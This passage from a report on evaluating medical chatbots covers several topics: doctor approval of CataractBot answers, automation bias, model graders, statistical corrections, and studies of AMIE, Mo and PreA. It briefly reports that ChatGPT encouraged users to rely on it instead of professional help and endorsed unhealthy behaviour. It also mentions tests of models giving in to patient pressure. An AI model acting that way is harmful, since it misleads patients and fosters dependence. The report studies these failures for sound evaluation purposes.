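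*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure such differences by comparing an LLM's draft, sentence by sentence, with the reply a clinician wrote to the same message, and counting what the clinician would have to add or delete. On one set of 300 messages, drafts from small models contained 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the draft text matched anything in the clinicians' replies. But the drafts covered about three-quarters of the same themes, such as test results or plans for follow-up.

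Those figures are less alarming because clinicians don't normally write the same reply as each other. Seegmiller and colleagues therefore had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages, to score one clinician's reply as though it were a draft for another. Sankara could do something similar by sending a sample of CataractBot's answers to all of its doctors. An approval rate of 84% would put the bot well below the doctors if they approved 95% of each other's answers, but about level with them if they approved 85%.

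### How carefully doctors check

Doctors can reply yes to CataractBot with one tap, but replying no means typing a correction. This gives a doctor who slightly disagrees a reason to let the answer pass. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that doctors do this.

In one study, nine eye doctors at Sankara's hospitals in Hyderabad and Jaipur answered 144 questions from CataractBot's users. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third could tell the model how to revise its draft. Two other doctors then rated each answer without knowing how it was written.

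| Method | Mean time | Mean length | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | 52 seconds | 90 characters | 14 of 144 |
| Edit the draft directly | 28 seconds | 335 characters | 7 of 144 |
| Tell the model what to change | 46 seconds | 352 characters | 5 of 144 |

Doctors who could edit directly changed 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). When they made changes, they took 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. The averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each of those drafts, which is enough to read about 55 words but leaves little time to think about them.

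One doctor told the researchers that he had not corrected the chatbot's advice to take a head bath after one week, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of using one's own judgement. CataractBot's log would have recorded his decision as an approval.

However, raters scored answers based on drafts higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers doctors wrote alone. Doctors working from memory wrote very short answers and worried about forgetting something. A draft that a doctor mildly disagrees with may still be better than what that doctor would type in under a minute.

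The kinds of edit also differed between systems. CataractBot's checkers mostly added information, but in this experiment deletions were most common (63, against 43 additions and 27 corrections). GPT-4o wrote long, general answers, while CataractBot could use only what was in its knowledge base. Some edits mattered for safety or comfort. One draft gave the fasting time as six hours, which suits a general anaesthetic, but doctors at Sankara normally use a local one and ask for two hours. Another contained the false claim that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye.

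Researchers can plant errors to measure directly how many clinicians miss. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies, four with planted errors. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal properly with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

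If CataractBot's doctors also missed about 70% of errors, their 15 or so factual corrections would imply that they approved about 35 other errors. This is only an illustration, since planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than natural ones, and a cataract surgeon answers the same few questions every week. But it shows that a low rate of factual corrections doesn't establish a low rate of errors.

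Clinicians who reply to patients through hospital messaging systems accept far fewer drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the developers improved the prompts. In the Dutch-language study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 replies. They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in 227 replies, about a quarter of the total.

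The difference probably comes more from the task than from the quality of the models. Messages to a patient's own clinic often concern that patient's history, while CataractBot's users mostly ask common questions. The clinicians in the messaging studies could also ignore the draft and type a reply as usual. CataractBot has already sent its answer by the time the doctor sees it, so accepting it is easiest. Before comparing approval rates between two systems, an evaluator should check what a clinician has to do to disagree.

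### Did the answers improve?

Staff approved 65.60% of CataractBot's answers in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. This is a rise of 19 percentage points, or 29% of the starting rate, though Sachdeva and colleagues describe it as an improvement of 19.02%. They attribute the rise to the growing knowledge base. Experts in the first pilot also felt that answers improved over time.

Part of the rise is almost certainly a real improvement. Users ask the same questions repeatedly, so each new entry can help with many later answers. "I don't know" replies fell by about 8 percentage points. Since staff approved real answers much more often than those replies, this drop alone would account for about 5 of the 19 points.

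A change in the mix of questions could explain some of the remaining rise in approval. At the start of the study, most users were still waiting for surgery, and people asked about the schedule mainly on the day before their surgery. Later, more users would have been recovering and asking medical questions, which had higher approval rates. If the share of questions about logistics fell from 50% to 30%, for example, the overall approval rate would rise by about 6 points even if the bot did not improve.

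The checkers may have changed too. There were only four operating doctors, so the average approval rate could rise in a month when a lenient one checked more answers. Coordinators may have left fewer answers without a verdict, which would also raise the rate if it includes those answers. Doctors may also have become used to tapping yes. One doctor in Sharma's experiment felt that the drafts were changing how doctors think. If that happens over months, approval would rise because the doctors' judgments have moved closer to the bot's answers.

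The hospital could separate these explanations with little extra work by taking questions from the first month and answering each one twice, with the original knowledge base and with the final version. Doctors would then judge the answers in random order without knowing which version had produced them. Using the same questions and the same doctors would rule out most of the rival explanations. The hospital could also plant a few errors, which no patient would receive, to check whether the doctors were still reading carefully.

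Even if the answers did improve, the doctors' work might not have fallen much, because they still had to read and judge every answer. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether CataractBot saved staff time or informed patients better than the hospital's usual advice did.

### Later deployments on the same platform

Microsoft has released the software behind CataractBot as a platform called Build Your Own expert Bot. Microsoft Research's *HealthBots* (2023) lists versions for cancer patients and for people with diabetic eye disease. Another version, ASHABot, answers questions from ASHAs, India's community health workers. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes its early use in Rajasthan. Mohit Jain, who leads work on the platform, has given later figures for CataractBot and ASHABot in slides (Jain, in *DILBot*) and in a talk (Ho and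 Jain, in *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*).

| Bot and source | People | Questions or messages | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CataractBot, main study | 318 | 1,797 | 5.7 |
| CataractBot, Jain | over 1,800 | over 7,500 | about 4 |
| CataractBot, Ho and Jain | over 3,000 | over 10,000 | about 3 |
| ASHABot, Microsoft | 869 | over 24,000 | about 28 |
| ASHABot, Jain | over 2,750 | over 26,000 | about 9 |
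| ASHABot, Ho and Jain | over 11,000 | over 50,000 | about 5 |

Both bots reached many more people, but average use fell. The totals are rounded, and new health workers had less time to ask questions, so the true decline may be smaller. Early users of ASHABot may also have been unusually keen or had more help from project staff. Even among them, some wrote only once or twice, while others sent up to 20 messages in a day. A forecast based on the first 869 workers would have predicted about six times as many messages as the 11,000 workers actually sent.

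Jain's slides also report an approval rate of over 90% for CataractBot at three hospitals, but don't specify which answers it covers. In the original study, staff approved 88% of answers, excluding "I don't know" replies and answers without a verdict. If the newer figure also excludes these, the bot may hardly have improved, despite the apparent rise from 75%.

The newer CataractBot can also reuse answers. When a question resembles an earlier one, the patient receives the answer a doctor verified for the earlier question, and the bot asks whether it settles the new one. This saves doctors work and gives patients a checked answer immediately. But the doctor approved that answer for somebody else, and the new patient has to judge whether their situation is similar enough. A patient whose surgeon recommends two weeks without a head bath could receive another surgeon's verified advice to wait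 10 days.

ASHABot relies on checks even less. In the design Microsoft describes, the bot sends a group of nurses only the questions it can't answer, and the LLM combines their replies. Jain's slides quote a health worker who had given a three-month-old baby a vaccine meant for a six-month-old. She asked ASHABot, which answered that this was fine, and she was relieved because she felt unable to ask her supervising nurse. A chatbot that people aren't afraid to ask may reveal such mistakes. But if ASHABot answered her from its knowledge base, no nurse would have checked the answer or known that the baby might need follow-up.

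## Judging answers and finding harm in logs

Sankara's staff could check nearly every answer because CataractBot produced only about 75 a week. A general-purpose chatbot answers far more health questions than clinicians could read, so its evaluators have to use signals that don't require clinicians, such as users' ratings or another model's assessments, and have clinicians review only a small sample.

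### User ratings

Unell and colleagues studied an LLM assistant in a hospital's record system, where clinicians rated only 1.6% of their interactions with it. After the researchers removed follow-up questions and incomplete entries, 878 rated answers remained, a third of which had received a thumbs down. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict a thumbs down before the assistant began to answer, using the text of the question, the user's job and department, and which of two LLMs would reply.

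The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.719. This is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen rejected answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A model at this level can rank answers roughly, but it raises too many false alarms to be good at flagging rejected ones. At the setting that caught 167 of the 168 rejections in the test period, it also flagged 248 of the 259 answers that users had accepted.

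The model's predictions depended little on the text of the user's question. Its AUROC fell only to 0.715 without the text, and was 0.618 with the text alone. It was mostly predicting which users would be dissatisfied. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker and the reason for admission. The nurse practitioners may have needed only an overview, or they may have missed errors that a cardiologist would notice, and we can't tell which from a thumbs up.

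A rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of an error rate. It would fall if the hospital persuaded more nurse practitioners to leave ratings, even if the assistant's answers stayed the same.

Patients and carers are less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer. In a survey published in July 2026, Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 American caregivers to rate GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections (*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*). Before seeing any answers, over 80% of the caregivers said accuracy was of high or very high importance. But their overall satisfaction depended more on how useful they found an answer than on how accurate it seemed to them. Each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 2.53, compared with 1.81 for perceived accuracy. The researchers did not ask caregivers how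 harmful an answer might be, because judging that takes medical training.

Many of the caregivers found the answers too long. Medical disclaimers raised their trust in serious situations and lowered it in minor ones. Since most questions are about minor problems, a developer who tuned a chatbot for higher ratings might cut the warnings that matter in the few serious cases.

### Grading without a reference answer

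HealthBench's model grader uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Logged conversations have no such criteria, so a model grading them gets only general instructions and must infer what a good answer would have contained. If it doesn't infer that a sudden, severe headache needs an ambulance, it will approve a reply that attributes the pain to stress.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether models can detect when an answer leaves out something a patient needs to stay safe. Clinicians marked the omissions in 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy, and three models then graded the same answers under several kinds of instructions. The best AUROC was 0.56, little better than guessing. On a second set, drawn from HealthBench, it was 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch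 90% of the incomplete ones, so the models would have saved them almost no work.

Even when an AI grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader flagged a missing warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. The strongest grader in the study was GPT-5 Mini, and current models may detect more omissions.

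Graders have done better in other tests. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the grader's scores were within one point of clinicians' scores in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality being rated. Clinicians were that close to each other in 63% to 93% of cases. The grader agreed with clinicians least on clinical safety. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used simulated emergency patients to test whether models give in to pressure. A panel of three graders agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on when a model had given in. But one physician put 5% of the 95 conversations in a third category, avoidance, and the other put 11% there, while the panel put none. Graders can therefore agree closely with physicians overall and still miss every case of a rarer behaviour.

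Graders seem to do well when the evidence is in the conversation, such as when a model plainly gives in to the user. They seem to do badly when they have to notice that something is missing, which safety checks on health advice often require. Yet *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of this kind of grading, found that researchers had paid less attention to safety monitoring than to diagnosis and triage.

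### A grader applied to real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to grade the 15,555 health conversations that ChatGPT users in four countries had donated. They chose a Google model so that an OpenAI model would not be grading OpenAI's answers. Gemini scored each reply from 1 to 7 for safety, and the researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply. They called a conversation high-risk if it scored 3 or less.

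In each country, between 21% and 26% of conversations were high-risk. The share was 8% to 12% for general health information and 40% to 48% for questions about a condition and its care. In one harmful exchange, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

For the 5,657 conversations where it was possible, the researchers then gave the grader a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had passed were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, which makes sense because heavy lifting is safe for most people but may not be for someone who has just had surgery. However, information about a user's illnesses may also lead the grader to overestimate the risk. Only a clinician's review of the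 changed ratings could show how often that happened.

To check the original verdicts, one of the two researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one. This supports the verdicts less strongly than the result suggests, because the reader knew the grader had flagged these conversations and was looking for faults. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the true rate would be higher if the grader missed any risky answers. However, it would be lower if some of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

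The high-risk share also rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Newer models may refuse less and so give more risky advice. The scoring rule could also explain the rise, since a longer conversation has more replies and so more chances of a low score. Comparing single replies instead of whole conversations would help to separate these explanations.

### Correcting the grader's count

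Clinicians can make a grader's results much more useful by labelling a sample of the same answers. The sample gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity, the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of harmful ones the grader caught and acceptable ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

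Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader flags 20% of conversations, about the share in the four-country study, and catches 80% of the harmful ones, the true rate of harmful conversations depends heavily on the grader's specificity.

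| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 85% | 8% |
| 80% | 0% |

Without a blinded check of both flagged and unflagged conversations, nobody can tell which row applies to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's figure.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 labelled answers to narrow the confidence interval to 10 percentage points. An interval that wide is good enough for a problem that affects a fifth of conversations, but useless for one that affects one in a thousand. At that rate, even a grader with 99% specificity would flag about ten acceptable answers for every harmful one.

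The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labelled sample as on everything else. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when evaluators use one labelled sample to compare two models, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model and still look precise if the grader judges one model's answers more accurately than the other's. A hospital that replaces its chatbot should therefore ask clinicians to label some of the new chatbot's answers.

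The clinicians' labels aren't perfect either. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which covers simulated mental health conversations, two people's safety ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. Having several clinicians label each answer would help but would multiply the cost.

### What users do next

Every log records some behaviour that might show whether an answer helped. A user who asks the same question twice may have found the first answer useless, or may have tapped the button twice or wanted to see whether the chatbot would give the same answer again. Unell and colleagues removed questions that the same person repeated within an hour. This was a sensible way to avoid counting duplicates, but it may also have removed some questions from clinicians who were trying again after a bad answer.

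An abandoned chat is just as ambiguous, since the user may have left to follow the advice. A developer who treats long conversations as a sign of success would count that chat as a failure.

People may return to a chatbot because they trust it, because they are still ill, or because they have come to depend on it. In a quarter of the 128 risky conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, ChatGPT endorsed unhealthy behaviour or encouraged the user to rely on it instead of professional help. A chatbot that often did this might still get many return visits.

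These signals are more useful for choosing which chats to read. For example, clinicians could read 100 chats with a repeated question and 100 without, not knowing which were which. If they found many more bad answers in the first group, repeated questions would be a useful filter.

### How many clean chats rule out a rare harm

Suppose clinicians read 100 randomly chosen chats and find nothing harmful. The true rate of harm may still be above zero. If a share *p* of all chats is harmful, the chance that a single chat is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* chats are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

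(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, 100 chats without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to 3%. The physicians watching AMIE's conversations with 100 patients never had to stop one for safety, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 chats without harm, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

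The rule assumes that the chats are a random sample, that they are independent, and that the clinicians reading them notice every harmful answer. If the clinicians noticed only half, the limit would double to 6 ÷ n. An evaluator also learns less from thirty chats with one person than from thirty with different people. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

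### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The maker of Ash, a mental health chatbot, has used several of these methods together. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which a user mentioned suicide or self-harm and received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. Separate safety software already scans for these mentions and displays a banner with sources of help. A model grader checked 20,000 conversations four times each. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the grader had flagged but the safety software had missed.

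The psychologists confirmed a risk in 80 of these conversations. Ash itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of them and failed to in three. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is three of the 800 conversations that the grader flagged. The rate is 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, and 3.8% of the 80 in which the safety software had missed a real risk. The 3.8% rate is the relevant one for someone whose message gets past that software.

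Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the grader's verdicts. The grader had flagged all six that contained a risk, along with five of the other 594, and all six users had received crisis resources. By the rule of three, failures could affect up to 0.5% of all conversations, but only 1% of the sample involved any risk. For the people at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39%, because (1 − 0.39)⁶ is about 5%. The 77 successes out of 80 are much better evidence that Ash usually responds properly.

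In one of the three failures, the user left positive feedback and said that an urge to self-harm had passed after the conversation. The conversation still failed under the audit's rule because Ash had not provided any crisis resources, although the user had received them a week earlier.

### Reading the riskiest chats first

Clinicians find more harm if they focus on chats likely to contain it. Suppose a service has 100,000 chats, of which 100 are harmful, and clinicians have time to read 1,000. A filter flags 2,000 chats as risky, and the clinicians read mostly those.

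| Group | Chats | Harmful chats | Chats read | Harmful chats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 80 | 800 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 20 | 200 | probably 0 |

The auditors' sample of 1,000 chats contains 32 harmful ones, while a random sample of that size would contain about one. Reporting 32 in 1,000 as the rate for the whole service would therefore exaggerate it about thirty times. To estimate the total, the auditors have to scale the count from each group up to the group's full size. The 32 cases are 4% of the flagged chats they read, which suggests about 80 harmful chats among all 2,000 flagged.

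The auditors found no harm in 200 unflagged chats, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the harm rate in that group, or 1,470 of the 98,000 chats. They can't tell whether the whole service has about 80 harmful chats or more than 1,500. If they had read 1,000 chats at random and found one harmful, the upper limit for the whole service would be under 500. Weighted sampling is better for finding faults to fix, but showing that harm is rare requires reading many ordinary chats.

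### Linking chats to medical records

A clinician who reads a chat can judge the risk in the advice but usually can't see whether anyone came to harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they observed risk scores, not health outcomes. With users' consent, researchers could study outcomes through record linkage, matching each person's chats to that person's hospital records and looking for emergency visits, diagnoses or deaths in the following days. Nobody seems to have published such a study of a general-purpose chatbot.

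Linkage would also let researchers start with patients who came to harm. For example, they could identify patients with a confirmed brain bleed and read what each had asked a chatbot beforehand, instead of searching thousands of chats about headaches for a few bleeds. They could then count how many of these patients the chatbot had advised to seek emergency care. This would directly test under-triage in real users, though it would miss anyone who died before reaching hospital or went to a hospital outside the study.

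Showing that the chatbot caused harm would be harder. People ask about symptoms because they are ill, so chatbot users would have more hospital visits than other people even if every answer were perfect. Researchers would need to compare users who had similar symptoms but received different advice. They would also need to know who each user was, but most log studies remove that information to protect privacy.

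### Case reports

Doctors sometimes discover harm without a log. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the normal maximum is about 7. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital before recovering.

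The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. He had read that bromide can replace chloride. This is true for some purposes, such as cleaning, and ChatGPT may not have suggested eating it. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but does not establish what he was told.

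A report like this can reveal a danger that benchmark designers would probably never have thought of, and they can write a test case for it. It can't show how common the danger is, because nobody knows how many people asked the same thing or how many others were harmed without a doctor reporting it. Counts of published incidents have the same weakness, and they can include one person more than once. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the outlet's second article about this man, dates the medical report to 2026 instead of 2025, so someone compiling incidents from the news could easily record him as two patients.

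Drug safety researchers have long worked with such reports. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the number of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Instead, investigators can compare the number of cases with the number they would expect by chance among everyone who took the drug. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, to allow for unreported ones.

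The same comparison would work better for some chatbot harms than others. Bromide poisoning is now so rare that even a few cases among people who had asked about replacing salt would be strong evidence of a problem. Brain bleeds are common enough that, among hundreds of millions of users, many will by coincidence happen soon after a chat. OpenAI could supply part of the missing denominator by searching its logs for people who asked how to replace chloride and checking what ChatGPT told them, although it could not tell from the logs who went on to eat bromide.

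## Studies of chatbots with real patients

Researchers get logs and case reports after the event, and these often leave out much of what happened. In a planned study, researchers choose who can take part and what to measure before it starts, and they can follow patients from the chat to the appointment and check their medical records. Few such studies of patient-facing chatbots exist, and doctors supervised every chat in the first two described here.

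### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues studied AMIE, Google's chatbot for interviewing patients before visits, from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. Participants had to be existing adult patients with an account on the practice's online portal and an urgent care appointment for a single complaint. They also needed English and a computer, and could not be pregnant or have a mental health complaint or an emergency. The researchers paid $25 for the chat and another $25 for an optional interview, and raised the payments to $50 midway because recruitment was slow.

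Seven internal medicine physicians shared the job of watching the chats live over a video call, with their cameras and microphones off. They had to stop a chat if they had an immediate concern that someone would come to harm, if the conversation caused serious distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The team paused after the first ten patients to review every transcript.

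| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled at the practice | 1,452 |
| Patients who agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started | 114 |
| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Also attended the appointment | 98 |

Of the 14 people who started but did not finish, 12 had technical problems or did not follow the study's procedures. The other two raised concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Their appointment records listed other reasons for the visit, so a clinic that screens patients by recorded complaint can't keep all such subjects out of its chatbot's conversations.

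*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The preprint describes 100 patients and coverage of the journal version 98, because two people finished the chat but missed their appointments. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts that day, so state law did not allow the planned telehealth visit.

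No supervisor took the drastic step of stopping a chat, but some spoke up during one. The preprint reports three such cases. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. Another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. The two counts may define a correction differently. By either count, a few patients in every hundred got something from the physician that they would have missed using AMIE alone at home.

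Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this may have discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe.

### How accurate was AMIE?

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether AMIE's list of diagnoses included it or a very close match.

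| Part of AMIE's list | Contained the final diagnosis |
|---|---|
| First suggestion | 55 of 98 (56%) |
| First three | 73 of 98 (75%) |
| Whole list, up to seven | 88 of 98 (90%) |

Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, writes that the AI got the diagnosis right 90% of the time, but this means that the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in its list of seven. Such a list can help a doctor who is about to examine the patient, but a patient at home would have to choose from it, and Bean's volunteers did little better than chance when choosing among possible diagnoses.

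In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. That clinician may have read AMIE's list of possible diagnoses first, so some of the agreement could reflect AMIE's influence. AMIE did slightly better in these cases than in those with a confirming test, which is consistent with such influence but could also be due to chance or to easier cases.

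Physicians who had not supervised the chat also rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans against those of the treating doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. AMIE had only the chat, and suggesting more tests would have been reasonable without an examination to narrow the possibilities.

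To hide the source of each list of diagnoses, the researchers cut the longer list, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one. They then asked the raters to guess the source. The raters made a guess in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, whereas chance would give 50%. Brodeur and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the blinding worked, but some raters could probably recognise AMIE's style, so their opinion of AI may have affected their scores.

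In earlier simulations with actors as patients, AMIE outperformed primary care physicians at diagnosis, but the physicians had to work by text. This advantage disappeared in the clinic, where doctors saw patients in the usual way. Real patients also tended to rate AMIE lower than the actors had, especially on trust. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential.

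### What a study with one group can establish

Every patient in the study used AMIE. This design is enough to show whether a clinic can run such a system and what problems arise. For example, doctors returned surveys for 60 visits, and before 16 of those visits they had no chance to read the transcript. The software also slowed down so much after 50 chats that the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the accuracy figures combine results from two models.

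A study without a comparison group can also reveal a serious danger, as it would have if AMIE had told a patient with crushing chest pain to rest at home.

Benefits are much harder to establish this way. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, but they might have said the same about a questionnaire or a nurse's phone call. The title of Google's announcement suggests that AI could improve relationships between patients and doctors. The evidence comes largely from interviews with 20 patients and the ten doctors who saw the most participants, and nobody measured those relationships in similar visits without AMIE.

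Surveying the same patients before and after the chat provides limited evidence of the chatbot's effect. Patients' attitudes to AI became more positive after they used AMIE and remained so after the appointment. But they answered the second survey after the supervising physician had talked to them and dealt with their concerns, so part of the change may be due to the physician.

### Mo: randomising an offer

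*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in France that had a comparison group. Alan, a health insurer, lets its members ask a doctor questions through its app. For three weeks in autumn 2024, the researchers tested Mo, a chatbot that combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Alan funded the work and employs most of the researchers. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

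Members started 1,566 conversations during Mo's working hours. Mo classed 640 of them as out of scope because they concerned insurance or paperwork, or showed signs of mental distress. For the other 926, the researchers randomised whether the member was offered Mo. In 474 conversations, the member could choose to start with Mo or wait for a doctor, and in the remaining 452 a doctor answered as usual.

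| Response to the offer | People |
|---|---|
| No reply within 15 minutes, so a doctor took over | 53 |
| Declined | 81 |
| Accepted but did not finish | 42 |
| Accepted and finished the chat with Mo | 298 |

Lizée and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 81%, which excludes people who did not reply to the offer. Of everyone who got the offer, 72% accepted and 63% finished.

A doctor had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, and could hide a message and take over the conversation. When Mo had finished, the doctor always wrote to the patient to confirm or add to the advice. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot supervised by a doctor with a doctor alone.

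Members in the Mo group rated the usefulness of the conversation at 4.58 out of 5, against 4.42 in the control group. They also rated the information slightly clearer (3.73 against 3.62 out of 4), while trust and how well members felt understood differed little between the groups. Lizée and colleagues report that the first two differences are statistically significant (p < 0.05), but give no confidence intervals. Speed could account for some of the satisfaction, since Mo typically replied in 12 seconds and the doctors in nearly five minutes.

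The bigger problem is that only 17% of the Mo group and 24% of the control group left a rating. If the Mo group had responded at the control group's rate, it would have left about 33 more ratings on top of roughly 80. If those extra ratings had averaged 4.0, the Mo group's score would have dropped to about 4.41, erasing its lead. We can't know what the missing ratings would have been, but people who gave up on Mo may well have been less likely to rate it.

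The supervising doctors judged 95% of the 298 finished conversations good or excellent. They called none dangerous overall but marked one as containing a potentially dangerous inaccuracy. They rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid three. These doctors knew they were rating Mo, and nobody rated the control group's conversations in the same way. An error rate for doctors typing quick replies on a phone app would have been a useful comparison.

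The woman with the sudden headache would have qualified for Mo's study but not AMIE's. If Mo had reassured her, a doctor should have seen the message within 15 minutes. But the study's 298 conversations, mostly with people in their twenties and thirties, are unlikely to have included even one brain bleed.

### Randomised trials in China

The largest trial with a no-chatbot group took place at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without first visiting a general practitioner. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. They randomly assigned 2,138 patients and relatives to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

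The trial had three primary outcomes, with these results for PreA alone against no chatbot:

| Primary outcome | PreA alone | No chatbot | Relative difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | 28.7% shorter (22.7 to 34.8) |
| Doctors' rating of the report's value, out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 | 113.1% higher (107.4 to 118.7) |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 | 16.0% higher (13.5 to 18.5) |

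The first result is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for the control report. Even with that reading time included, PreA reduced the doctor's work per patient by about 24%. Patients spent longer overall because the chat took three and a half minutes.

The 113% increase is less impressive than it looks. The control report gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have been more valuable. The percentage is also misleading because it depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the averages would be 2.69 and 0.73, and the increase would be 268%. It is clearer to say that the averages differed by about two points on a five-point scale.

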